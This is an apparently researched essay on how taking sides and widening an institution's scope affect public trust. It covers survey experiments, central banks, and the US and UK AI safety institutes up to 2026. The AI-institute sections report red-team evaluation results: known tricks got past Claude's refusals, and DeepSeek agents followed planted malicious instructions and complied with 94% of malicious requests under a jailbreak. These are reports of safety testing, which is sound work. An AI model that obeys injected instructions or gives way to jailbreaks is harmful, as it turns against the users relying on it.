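Trump's own supporters were 18 points less likely to choose the group after it endorsed Trump, and Biden's supporters were 11 points less likely after it endorsed Biden. These figures are rough because each version had only about 200 readers, split among three kinds of voter. According to the preprint, Get Outdoors also won 48.1% of the vote with no endorsement, 35.1% after backing Biden and 16.8% after backing Trump. These percentages add up to 100%, as do those for each rival group, apart from rounding. They therefore seem to show how each organisation's votes were split across the three versions, not its share of the vote within each version, so the figures for each candidate's supporters are the better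 guide.

The last study did make an organisation seem less political. Clark and colleagues told 806 people about an invented society of economics professors. In two versions, a former Democratic or Republican governor urged the members to support that party's policies in their research, and the society's advisers then discussed how the party's values should shape its agenda. Both versions lowered trust in the society and in economists generally. In another version, the society heard a speech on neutrality and announced well-funded measures to keep politicians and lobbyists out of its research. Readers of that version rated the society as less politicised than the control group did, but did not trust it more.

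So an institution may lose trust by seeming political and not recover it by seeming neutral. But the evidence for that asymmetry comes from one experiment, about a society that had no scandal to recover from. The measures might do more for an institution that people already regard as partisan, if people found them credible. The paper was posted as a preprint in September 2023 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. Clark and colleagues preregistered five of the six studies.

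### Scientific journals and the White House

A real endorsement gave similar results, with one important difference. Before the 2020 election the journal *Nature* endorsed Biden, mainly because of Trump's handling of the pandemic and attitude to science. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* describes an experiment that Zhang ran on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Some read a message about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

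Trump supporters who read about the endorsement had much less confidence in *Nature*. Their belief that its editors gave well-informed advice was 0.845 standard deviations lower than in the control group, and their belief that the editors were unbiased was 0.633 lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large.) Among Biden supporters, belief that the editors were well informed rose by 0.108, and belief that they were unbiased rose by 0.045, which could be chance. The gap between Trump and Biden supporters on whether the editors were well informed widened by about 0.95 standard deviations, nearly all of it because Trump supporters lost confidence.

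The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. In the control group, 37.1% of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement. Trust in American scientists in general moved in the same directions, but by smaller amounts. Opinions of Biden and Trump did not change.

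Biden supporters' slight gain conflicts with the park rangers' result, where each candidate's own supporters also turned away. *Nature* had explained its choice by citing science and public health, which its readers might think a scientific journal is entitled to judge, while a hiking group has no obvious reason to take sides in a presidential election. People may be more forgiving of an institution that backs their own side when its statement is close to its expertise, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

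*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (preprint, March 2026) describes three later experiments with 6,281 people. They covered journals that endorsed the Democratic candidate or opposed the Republican one in 2020 or 2024. According to the abstract, trust in science declined significantly, mainly among moderates and conservatives. People also thought less of scientists' impartiality, ability and good intentions, and of scientific institutions. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but the decline among moderates means that the damage reached beyond committed opponents.

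All of these journals favoured Democrats, so the experiments on them can't show what would happen if a well-known scientific body endorsed a Republican. The results for park rangers suggest that such a body would lose even more, at least in samples like these.

### Scientists' political posts

An institution can also come to look partisan because of the people who work in it. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined what 97,737 American academics posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44% had taken a position at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

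Alabrese and colleagues then asked 1,700 Americans to rate made-up academics, whose profiles included posts based on real ones. Respondents rated politically neutral academics as the most credible, and credibility ratings fell as the posts became more partisan. The main results were the same when they repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people.

| Scientist's posts | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
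|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

These averages combine readers who reacted differently. Democrats rated Democratic-leaning scientists about as highly as neutral ones, and Republican-leaning scientists lower. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists, but lost some confidence in those furthest to the right and more in Democratic-leaning ones. Together with Zhang's results, this weakens the claim that both sides punish politicisation equally. Partisans may mildly dislike politicisation on their own side, ignore it or mildly like it. In each of these experiments the other side reacted worse, and its reaction largely determines cross-party trust.

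In a further test, limited to economists, Alabrese and colleagues separated the effect of showing a party leaning from the effect of sharing research on a political subject. Some profiles shared research on a politically charged topic, and some also revealed the economist's party leaning. Republicans found economists less credible if they merely shared research that went against Republican views, while Democrats found economists more credible if they shared research that suited Democratic views. An expert can therefore lose credibility with part of the audience by working on a divisive subject, without endorsing anyone. This matters for agencies, which seldom endorse candidates but often take on divisive subjects.

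Speaking in public does not in itself reduce trust in scientists, and whether people object seems to depend on the cause. Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, had 8,441 people in ten countries read short news items about invented scientists. Scientists described as outspoken about their own research, including on social media, scored slightly higher for honesty, by 0.028 on a four-point scale, and were no less trusted on the other measures. The researchers had expected people to distrust scientists who campaigned. They had deliberately avoided polarised subjects such as vaccines and climate change, and used topics such as heat-storing bricks. Alabrese and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which climate scientists' advocacy did little harm to their credibility unless they supported nuclear power.

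### A central bank that takes on climate change

Unlike the institutions above, the ECB took on a new task when it began to address climate change. Eickmeier and Petersen (2024), in *The ECB's climate activities and public trust*, surveyed 4,151 German households about this in June 2023. After a short description of the ECB's climate activities, 69% said these strengthened their trust in the ECB, and about 30% said they weakened it.

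The 69% figure is less impressive than it looks. Everyone in the survey read the description, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. The question offered four answers, which were that the climate work strengthened or weakened trust, either somewhat or greatly. There was no "no effect" option, and only people who skipped the question were offered "don't know". Most of the 69% chose "strengthens somewhat", which someone with no strong feelings and a mild liking for the environment would probably pick.

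*Green Central Bank Measures and Public Trust* (Horváth, Kolozsi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 1,000 Hungarian adults about their own central bank in the spring of 2023. Unlike the German survey, it offered "no effect" as an answer, and 55% chose it, while 37% said that green measures would improve their trust and 6% that they would reduce it. If Germans feel much the same, many of those who reported a change in trust, in either direction, had no real change to report. Neither survey measured trust before and after, so both recorded what people believe about their own reactions.

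Still, the reasons people gave in Germany are useful because some concern scope directly. Of those whose trust rose, 63% (about 43% of all respondents) agreed that the ECB was right to take on responsibility "beyond its original objectives" and support a green economy. Those whose trust fell made recognisable complaints about mission creep. Of this group, 66% (roughly one in five of all respondents) feared for the bank's independence, 57% feared that it would neglect price stability, and 54% thought it had no expertise in the subject.

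Whether someone made such a complaint depended heavily on how concerned they were about climate change. Eickmeier and Petersen scored the answers so that "weakens somewhat" and "strengthens somewhat" were one point apart. Each extra point of climate concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with a score 0.118 points higher, after controlling for prior trust in the ECB, age, income and other factors. Two otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the scale would therefore differ by about 1.2 points, enough to turn a loss of trust into a gain. The survey asked about climate concern near the start, which may have encouraged people to answer with it in mind.

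Randomised trials have a comparison group, and two of them found no immediate gain when an institution stepped outside its role. The larger, *Credibility Gains from Central Bank Communication with the Public* (Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny, 2023), used the ECB's monthly survey of more than 10,000 consumers in six euro-area countries. In September 2021, respondents estimated the chance that the ECB would keep prices stable over the next three years. Those who had read nothing put it at 43% on average. Reading about the bank's new 2% inflation target raised this by about 2 percentage points, and adding an explanation of how the target helps the economy in bad times raised it by another 2.7 points. Adding a passage on climate change made no significant difference.

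Ehrmann and colleagues conclude that consumers on average do not share critics' concern about mission creep, but their result supports a narrower claim. They asked whether the ECB would succeed at its main task, not whether people trusted it or thought it should deal with climate change. The passage participants read also gave the official justification, that climate change mattered to the bank's mandate, without any objection to it. An average effect of zero could also hide a gain among people who worry about the climate and an equal loss among people who don't, as Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss divided views.

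Dräger and Nghiem (2023) measured trust itself in *Inflation Literacy, Inflation Expectations, and Trust in the Central Bank*. In March 2022 they divided 4,000 Germans into groups. One group read about the inflation target, and another read about the target and the ECB's commitment to consider climate change. Horváth and colleagues report that the climate message did not increase trust at the time but did three months later, in a follow-up that reached 2,851 of the participants. Most effects of this kind fade, so a delayed one is odd and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

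The public may also miss changes in a mandate. More than half of the people in Ehrmann and colleagues' survey had heard nothing about the ECB in the two months around its announcement, and only about one in ten had heard about its new strategy. Experiments that have people read about the climate work therefore show them something they would rarely see otherwise. Outside experiments, a widened mandate may not reduce trust until a politician or a newspaper attacks it.

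Bremer, Chwieroth and Mancosu (2026), in *When Central Banks Go Green*, tested such attacks in Germany and the Netherlands. Central banks buy bonds to push down long-term interest rates, and the policy is contested in both countries. In the first experiment, people chose between versions of a bond-buying programme whose features varied at random. They supported the programme significantly more when it set environmental conditions for buying companies' bonds.

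In their second experiment, Bremer and colleagues gave people arguments for and against green policy. Objections that it endangered price stability or lacked democratic legitimacy reduced support more than objections about lost jobs or falling asset values. People who trusted the central bank most responded most to arguments on both sides. So the German and Dutch public liked the new task but cared whether the bank was entitled to it. An accusation of mission creep can reduce support even where the work is popular, especially among people who trust the bank. Bremer and colleagues measured support for a policy, not trust in the bank, so it is an inference that such accusations also harm trust.

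### Taking sides and widening scope

These findings don't contradict each other, because an endorsement is different from a wider mandate. Get Outdoors and *Nature* kept doing the same kind of work after their endorsements, but readers had learned whose side they were on, and many then doubted everything else they did. In the terms used for agencies, the park rangers became politicised without mission creep. The ECB took on a new subject without telling anyone how to vote or obviously favouring a party.

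These experiments provide strong evidence that taking sides reduces trust. The effect is large, has appeared in separate experiments on journals, scientists and invented organisations, and extends to others in the same profession. There is much weaker evidence that widening an institution's scope reduces trust by itself. The two trials on the ECB found no loss of trust, and the only clear harm came when researchers gave participants the argument that the bank was exceeding its role.

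The distinction is less clear in practice, because people may think an institution that raises a new subject is taking a side. Whether they do probably depends on the country. In Eickmeier and Petersen's survey, 81% of German households put their concern about climate change at 5 or more out of 10, so an institution that mentions the climate there is raising a worry most people share. In the United States, where climate policy divides the parties, the same announcement could look like siding with Democrats. The reaction to economists who merely shared politically charged research points the same way. But none of these studies tested the ECB's text on Americans, so this remains a prediction.

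The European studies also do not show that the consensus runs across parties, because they report results by age, income, education or concern about the climate, but not by vote. The 30% of German households who said they trusted the ECB less could be spread evenly over the electorate or concentrated among supporters of one or two parties. If they are concentrated, the climate work could lower cross-party trust while raising average trust.

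The treatments also differed in strength. The park rangers handed out campaign pamphlets, while people in the ECB trials read two sentences about climate risk. A text about a new task might have a larger effect if it were as emphatic as the pamphlets, and a park rangers' group might have a smaller one if it quietly expressed an opinion on a single law.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers randomly varied a safety agency's mandate and reported the effect on trust among each party's supporters. The ECB trials come closest, but a central bank is not a safety agency, the trials do not report results by party, and Ehrmann and colleagues did not measure trust.

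In such an experiment, every participant would read about an agency that does one uncontroversial job, such as inspecting food. A control group would read nothing more. Four other groups would also read that the agency had taken on a new task. Two of these groups would read about a task that both parties like, and two about a task that divides them. Within each pair, one group would read that Congress had voted for the change, and the other that the agency had reinterpreted its existing powers. The agency would take no side in any version. Participants would then say whether they trusted the agency, whether it was entitled to do the new work and how political it seemed.

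Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers. If a wider scope is harmful in itself, trust should fall in both parties, even for the popular task. If politicisation does the harm, trust should fall mainly for the divisive task and mainly in one party, and the people who lose trust should see the agency as more political. If people care about authorisation, a vote in Congress should reduce the loss of trust. As with polls, researchers would need to repeat the experiment under a president of the other party.

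To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between the parties, the experiment would need about 7,800 Democrats and Republicans, roughly a quarter more than took part in the three journal experiments together. If n people from each party read each version, the standard error of the change, the typical size of a chance error, is at most 1/√n, because the change combines four percentages (two parties, with and without the new task). Researchers normally want the effect to be 2.8 times the standard error, which makes n about 780 for each party in each of the five versions.

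## The United States AI safety institute from 2023 to 2026

The American AI safety institute has gone through several of the changes that an experiment on mission creep would vary. In three years it gained and lost work on content, changed its name twice and came under closer control from the White House. Its main job, testing advanced AI models for serious dangers, changed much less. The main polls on AI cover the government in general, not this small office, so its history is better evidence of who made each change than of how the change affected trust.

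| Date | Step | Scope | Speech and content | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding | Tests of advanced models, research, guidance | Labelling of AI-made content, work on bias | A unit of a standards agency |
| March 2025 | New agreement for its partners | Little change | Fairness and labelling out, "ideological bias" in | The new government's priorities |
| June 2025 | First renaming | Narrower, centred on national security | Foreign influence added | Commerce secretary's decision |
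| September 2025 | DeepSeek evaluation | Chinese models tested | Score for repeating Chinese state narratives | Carried out a White House plan |
| June 2026 | Reports reportedly stopped | A classified cyber test set up elsewhere | No change | Tighter |
| September 2026 | Order behind the second renaming | No change | No change | The president's preferred term |
| October and November 2026 | Staff answer to the White House | No change | No change | Much tighter |

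### Founding and first tests

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on the risks of advanced AI, and within days the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards and cannot punish companies. NIST (2024) described the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines for safe innovation. The executive branch had set this mandate without a vote in Congress, so a later president could change it without breaking a law.

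In June 2024 NIST presented the institute's plans to its outside advisory committee. The institute would test the most advanced models directly, looking first for capabilities that could threaten national security. It would also write guidance on detecting AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

The published tests kept to the first of these aims and did not judge the models' opinions. In August 2024 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. By the end of the year it had published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both carried out with its British counterpart. o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges it was given, against 35% for the best of the earlier models used for comparison. The testers also checked whether the models could help with biological research and with developing software and AI. They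 tried known tricks for getting past Claude's refusals, and most worked.

The work on synthetic content came directly from Biden's order, as NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* records. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* dates the final report to 20 November 2024. The report reviewed voluntary methods for recording where a file came from, marking it as AI-made with a hidden watermark, and detecting unmarked AI-made material. NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content A Call to Action* called the subject a priority for the institute and for the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, held that week.

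Labeling pictures as AI-made is a mild form of content policy, because the label doesn't indicate whether a picture is misleading. The president had openly ordered this work from the start, so it was not mission creep. But it gave an office that was looking for biological and cyber dangers a second subject, close to the one that had made CISA unpopular with Republicans.

The institute also had a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. Little is known about what they did, because NIST has not published the records of their meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In the agreement that members signed, NIST listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected. It encouraged members to find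 and fix model behaviour that discriminated by sex, race, age or wealth, and to develop tools for labelling synthetic content.

Work on bias had a stronger basis in law than tests for dangerous capabilities did. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to define what makes AI trustworthy and to cover fairness and bias. It had never voted to create an office that tests whether chatbots can help make weapons. If only Congress's authorisations counted, bias would belong near the centre of NIST's work and catastrophic risk at the edge, but few of the institute's critics or defenders saw it that way.

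### The charge of censorship

In December 2024, staff of the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts and was now trying to control what AI systems could say.

The committee's staff drew much of their evidence from the administration's own documents. Biden's order had committed the government to "advancing equity" and to fighting "algorithmic discrimination", and the staff took such phrases as instructions to build one side's politics into the models. They had also objected to federal research grants. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, the Republican congresswoman Harriet Hageman cites an earlier subcommittee report, from February 2024, which found that the National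 Science Foundation had given university and non-profit teams multi-million-dollar grants for AI tools to moderate online speech. She calls the tools "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools".

The best argument for the critics is that part of Biden's AI policy was mandatory. The order used a Cold War law on defence production to require companies that trained the largest models to give the government information about them, including safety test results. A company under that requirement may be reluctant to ignore the same government's advice on bias. Platforms were in a similar position when CISA forwarded posts to them.

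Still, the staff did not document a case in which an official told an AI company to make its model refuse a particular opinion. The research grants were mostly for tools to help people sort social media posts, which is very different from telling a chatbot what to say. The committee was evidently still looking for such a case in March 2025, when its chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and speech.

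"Algorithmic discrimination" also covers much that has nothing to do with speech. If a program that screens job applicants rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, correcting it doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. The same phrase can cover a chatbot's remarks about men and women, where the critics' worry makes more sense. Officials who used one term for both made the accusation easier to make. The report is a poor guide to the safety institute in particular, whose published tests dealt with biology, hacking and software.

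Its critics were also reacting to what had happened at other agencies. In a report, the Senate Commerce Committee asks members of Congress who are considering new AI agencies to remember CISA, which Congress created "with widespread bipartisan support" before, in the committee's view, the Biden administration used it for censorship. By this argument, bipartisan support at an agency's founding does little to prevent officials from misusing it later. The committee recommends a law, binding on administrations of either party, to make federal agencies' communications with private companies more transparent.

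### "Ideological bias" and the first renaming

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The revocation did not abolish the institute. In February, however, Fortune (2025) judged it effectively finished, after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month. No institute staff went with Vice President JD Vance to an international AI summit in Paris, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

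The institute survived, but in March NIST gave its consortium members a new agreement, as Wired first reported. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and dropped the passages on discrimination and on labelling synthetic content. It asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Genevieve Smith (2025) called the change short-sighted and argued that studying bias in AI is science, not ideology.

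Smith is right that some bias can be measured, for example by sending a screening program two applications that differ only in the name and comparing the results. But deciding which differences matter is partly a political judgement. "Ideological bias" is even harder to measure, because most disputed questions have no neutral answer to compare a model's answer with, and NIST did not offer a test for it. In both agreements, the government of the day asked scientists to improve models' output by a standard that the other party disputed, and the second standard was vaguer.

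On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Most of its new tasks nonetheless concerned national security. It would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign systems for hidden flaws and "malign foreign influence", and argue against burdensome regulation abroad.

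The change was political redirection, as was Britain's renaming of its institute earlier that year. The American institute's scope narrowed at home, where it no longer covered fairness or labelling, but widened abroad, because "malign influence" can mean propaganda as well as sabotage.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Its examples include an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, apparently a Google image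 generator that the company had paused in February 2024 after public ridicule.

The order is limited as content policy. It covers only government purchases, and it advises caution about regulating models on the private market. A buyer may also fairly ask for a product without a political slant. But a company usually sells the government much the same model that it sells to the public, and keeping two versions is expensive, so a condition in a federal contract can affect everyone's chatbot. Critics of the Biden administration had made the same kind of argument about indirect pressure.

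The institute had no role in enforcing the order. Trump had the White House budget office write the rules. A second order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws and suggested that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. So by the end of the year, the federal government was treating rules against discrimination as a threat to truthful speech, although two years earlier it had encouraged work against discrimination as part of safety.

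### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre itself took on political content when it tested DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed Washington in January 2025. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House told the centre to check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. On 30 September the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

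Most of the comparison was ordinary security testing. The evaluators ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and planted malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. When the evaluators used a common trick to get around refusals, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

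For the political measure, the evaluators asked the models about subjects that are sensitive in China and counted how often the answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that the evaluators considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones.

The result is plausible, since Chinese law requires public chatbots to respect the party's line. But to produce the score, government staff had to decide which statements about political subjects were misleading, a kind of judgement that critics had said no agency should make about Americans' posts. The test was also one-sided, since a model would have lost no points for repeating Washington's official positions. Nor does a ratio of four to one show whether the fault was common or rare. Lutnick used the findings to promote American products, declaring that "American AI dominates".

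The evaluation caused little dispute at home because both parties distrusted DeepSeek. A Democrat and a Republican had jointly introduced a House bill to keep it off government devices. The evaluation also differed from CISA's work on false claims, because the centre published a measurement and asked no company to remove anything. But CISA's work had also begun with foreign propaganda. A test for narratives would be just as easy to extend to Americans' claims, since its method works for any list of statements that officials consider misleading.

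Content work therefore came back from the other political side in 2025, though in different forms. The March agreement replaced one contested goal with another. The July order created a larger content policy than anything the institute had run, but placed it elsewhere in the government. The DeepSeek evaluation was the only case in which the centre's own staff scored political answers, and it covered the one subject where the parties mostly agreed. Despite the censorship complaint, the new administration kept an interest in models' opinions but changed which ones it worried about.

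### The centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

The consortium reappeared in May as the NIST AI Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. NIST restarted its group on chemical and biological security. Another group will work with the research arm of the American intelligence agencies on flaws in language models, including bias and misinformation. A year earlier, the White House had told NIST in its AI plan to remove references to misinformation from its main guidance on AI risk. The objection was apparently to using the word for what citizens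 say to one another, not for errors that might mislead an intelligence analyst.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes this as a sharp change of position. The assessment is a classified test of the models' skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake, and proposes that independent research centres with security clearances check the work.

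The order widened the government's role in catastrophic risk but did not extend it to speech. Trust depends largely on who can see the test results. About a week later, the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a model finds software weaknesses could help attackers. It is harder to justify withholding a summary from the public, since the institute published summaries for Claude and o1 in 2024.

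The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August and discussed it with companies, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the text was still secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

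Also in September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still used the old term. The centre's work does not depend on the word, so the change matters only because it makes a technical office sound like part of the president's programme.

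### Who the staff answer to

Control over the centre moved towards the White House at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. About six months earlier, around the time the centre lost its director, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

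On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

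Critics fear both politicisation and capture, although in 2026 the centre's mandate had hardly widened. The arrangement is harder to judge than an open transfer because it is informal. If Trump had moved CAISI to the White House by a published order, that would have been plain political redirection, and Congress could have objected. When staff stay in one department but take direction from another office, outsiders can't easily tell whose decision a test result reflects.

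The Associated Press contrasted CAISSI with the federal agency for road safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A driver who distrusts the president can still look up how a car performed. Now that CAISSI has stopped publishing reports, people have to trust its verdicts on AI models, which they are more willing to do when their own party is in power. The end of the reports and the centre's closer ties to the White House probably threaten its standing with Democrats more than its brief work on content threatened its standing with Republicans, although no poll has tested either effect.

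### The vote to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and give it a third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes disagreement only about funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte said that was too little for the centre's many responsibilities and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

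Committees had approved similar bills under Biden. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill to put the institute into law. That September the House science committee approved an earlier bill by Obernolte, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, to do the same for a similar centre. Neither became law. Members of both parties were willing to support the institute while it still worked on fairness and labelling, so the 2026 vote is weak evidence that a narrower mandate made agreement easier. The science committee's Republicans did not turn against the office after the Judiciary Committee published its report on censorship between the two House votes, although by 2026 their own administration had renamed it.

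A statute would prevent the president from giving the centre a new purpose by order. A future administration of either party that wanted to add work on misinformation or ideological bias would need to find a basis for it in the text or ask Congress for a vote. This protection would depend on the statute's wording, and a committee vote alone does not enact a statute.

### The bills pending in December 2026

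Members of Congress have also put forward three larger proposals on advanced AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. CAISI, by contrast, can only ask developers to cooperate.

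| Bill | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Evaluations and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

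The powers that Transformer describes deal with catastrophic risk, including dangerous capabilities, accidents and the speed of development, and none of them concerns what a model may say. The parties could still disagree about content through the definition of danger. Someone must decide which models are dangerous enough to block, and a loose definition could later stretch to models that spread false claims or, under a different president, to models thought to have a political slant. "Critical infrastructure" was also a security term until CISA's director applied it to what people believe. The MONITOR Act's power to withhold approval would be the most tempting to stretch, because a company waiting to release a product has a strong reason to satisfy whoever can delay it.

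One proposal that clearly concerns content raised no such worry. On the day it voted for Obernolte's bill, the science committee also approved, without a dissenting vote, a bill directing NIST to support research and standards for determining where digital content comes from. This is close to the labelling work that NIST had removed from its partners' agreement 15 months earlier. NIST's standards are voluntary, and none of the three proposals for a regulator with the power to block models includes the task of determining where content comes from.

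## AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries

Ministers made a similar change to Britain's AI safety institute in 2025, renaming it and taking bias out of its work. But a Labour government narrowed a body that Conservatives had founded, so the dispute over scope does not divide the British parties as it does those in Washington. The institute also kept studying how well AI systems can change people's minds, a subject very close to speech.

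### The founding and the first remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, and the government published its functions and scope a week later, according to the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year. They presented the plan to Parliament but did not ask for a vote, so the institute's mandate, like that of its American counterpart, rested on a government decision.

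*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out a plan for an institute whose mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do research and share information. It would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

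Ministers expected the early tests to cover four areas. The first was "dual-use" capabilities, which could help someone commit cybercrime or develop weapons. The second was societal impacts, including biased answers, discrimination, privacy, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. The other two were the strength of a system's safeguards and the risk of losing control over it. Ministers listed persuasion in both of the first two areas, alongside weapons and large-scale disinformation campaigns in the first and bias and psychological harm in the second.

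The UK AI Safety Institute's mission, to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, was wider than the agenda of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had announced a focus on misuse and loss of control. Ministers also wrote that the institute's areas of interest would probably expand as it grew. The institute could therefore take on a great deal of new work without mission creep, because nearly every effect of advanced AI might surprise somebody. By February 2024 it had hired Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts, according to a progress report by the AI Safety Institute.

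### "Not bias or freedom of speech"

On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

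Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Bias had been part of the founding plan, so the institute was either giving up a task or had never done much of it. Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas. Kyle was probably responding to the American dispute over censorship, since President Trump had signed the order against "ideological bias" three weeks earlier.

Kyle (2025) gave a different explanation to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", though he cited no survey. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on discrimination by AI systems. This division of work is reasonable, provided that the other programmes last.

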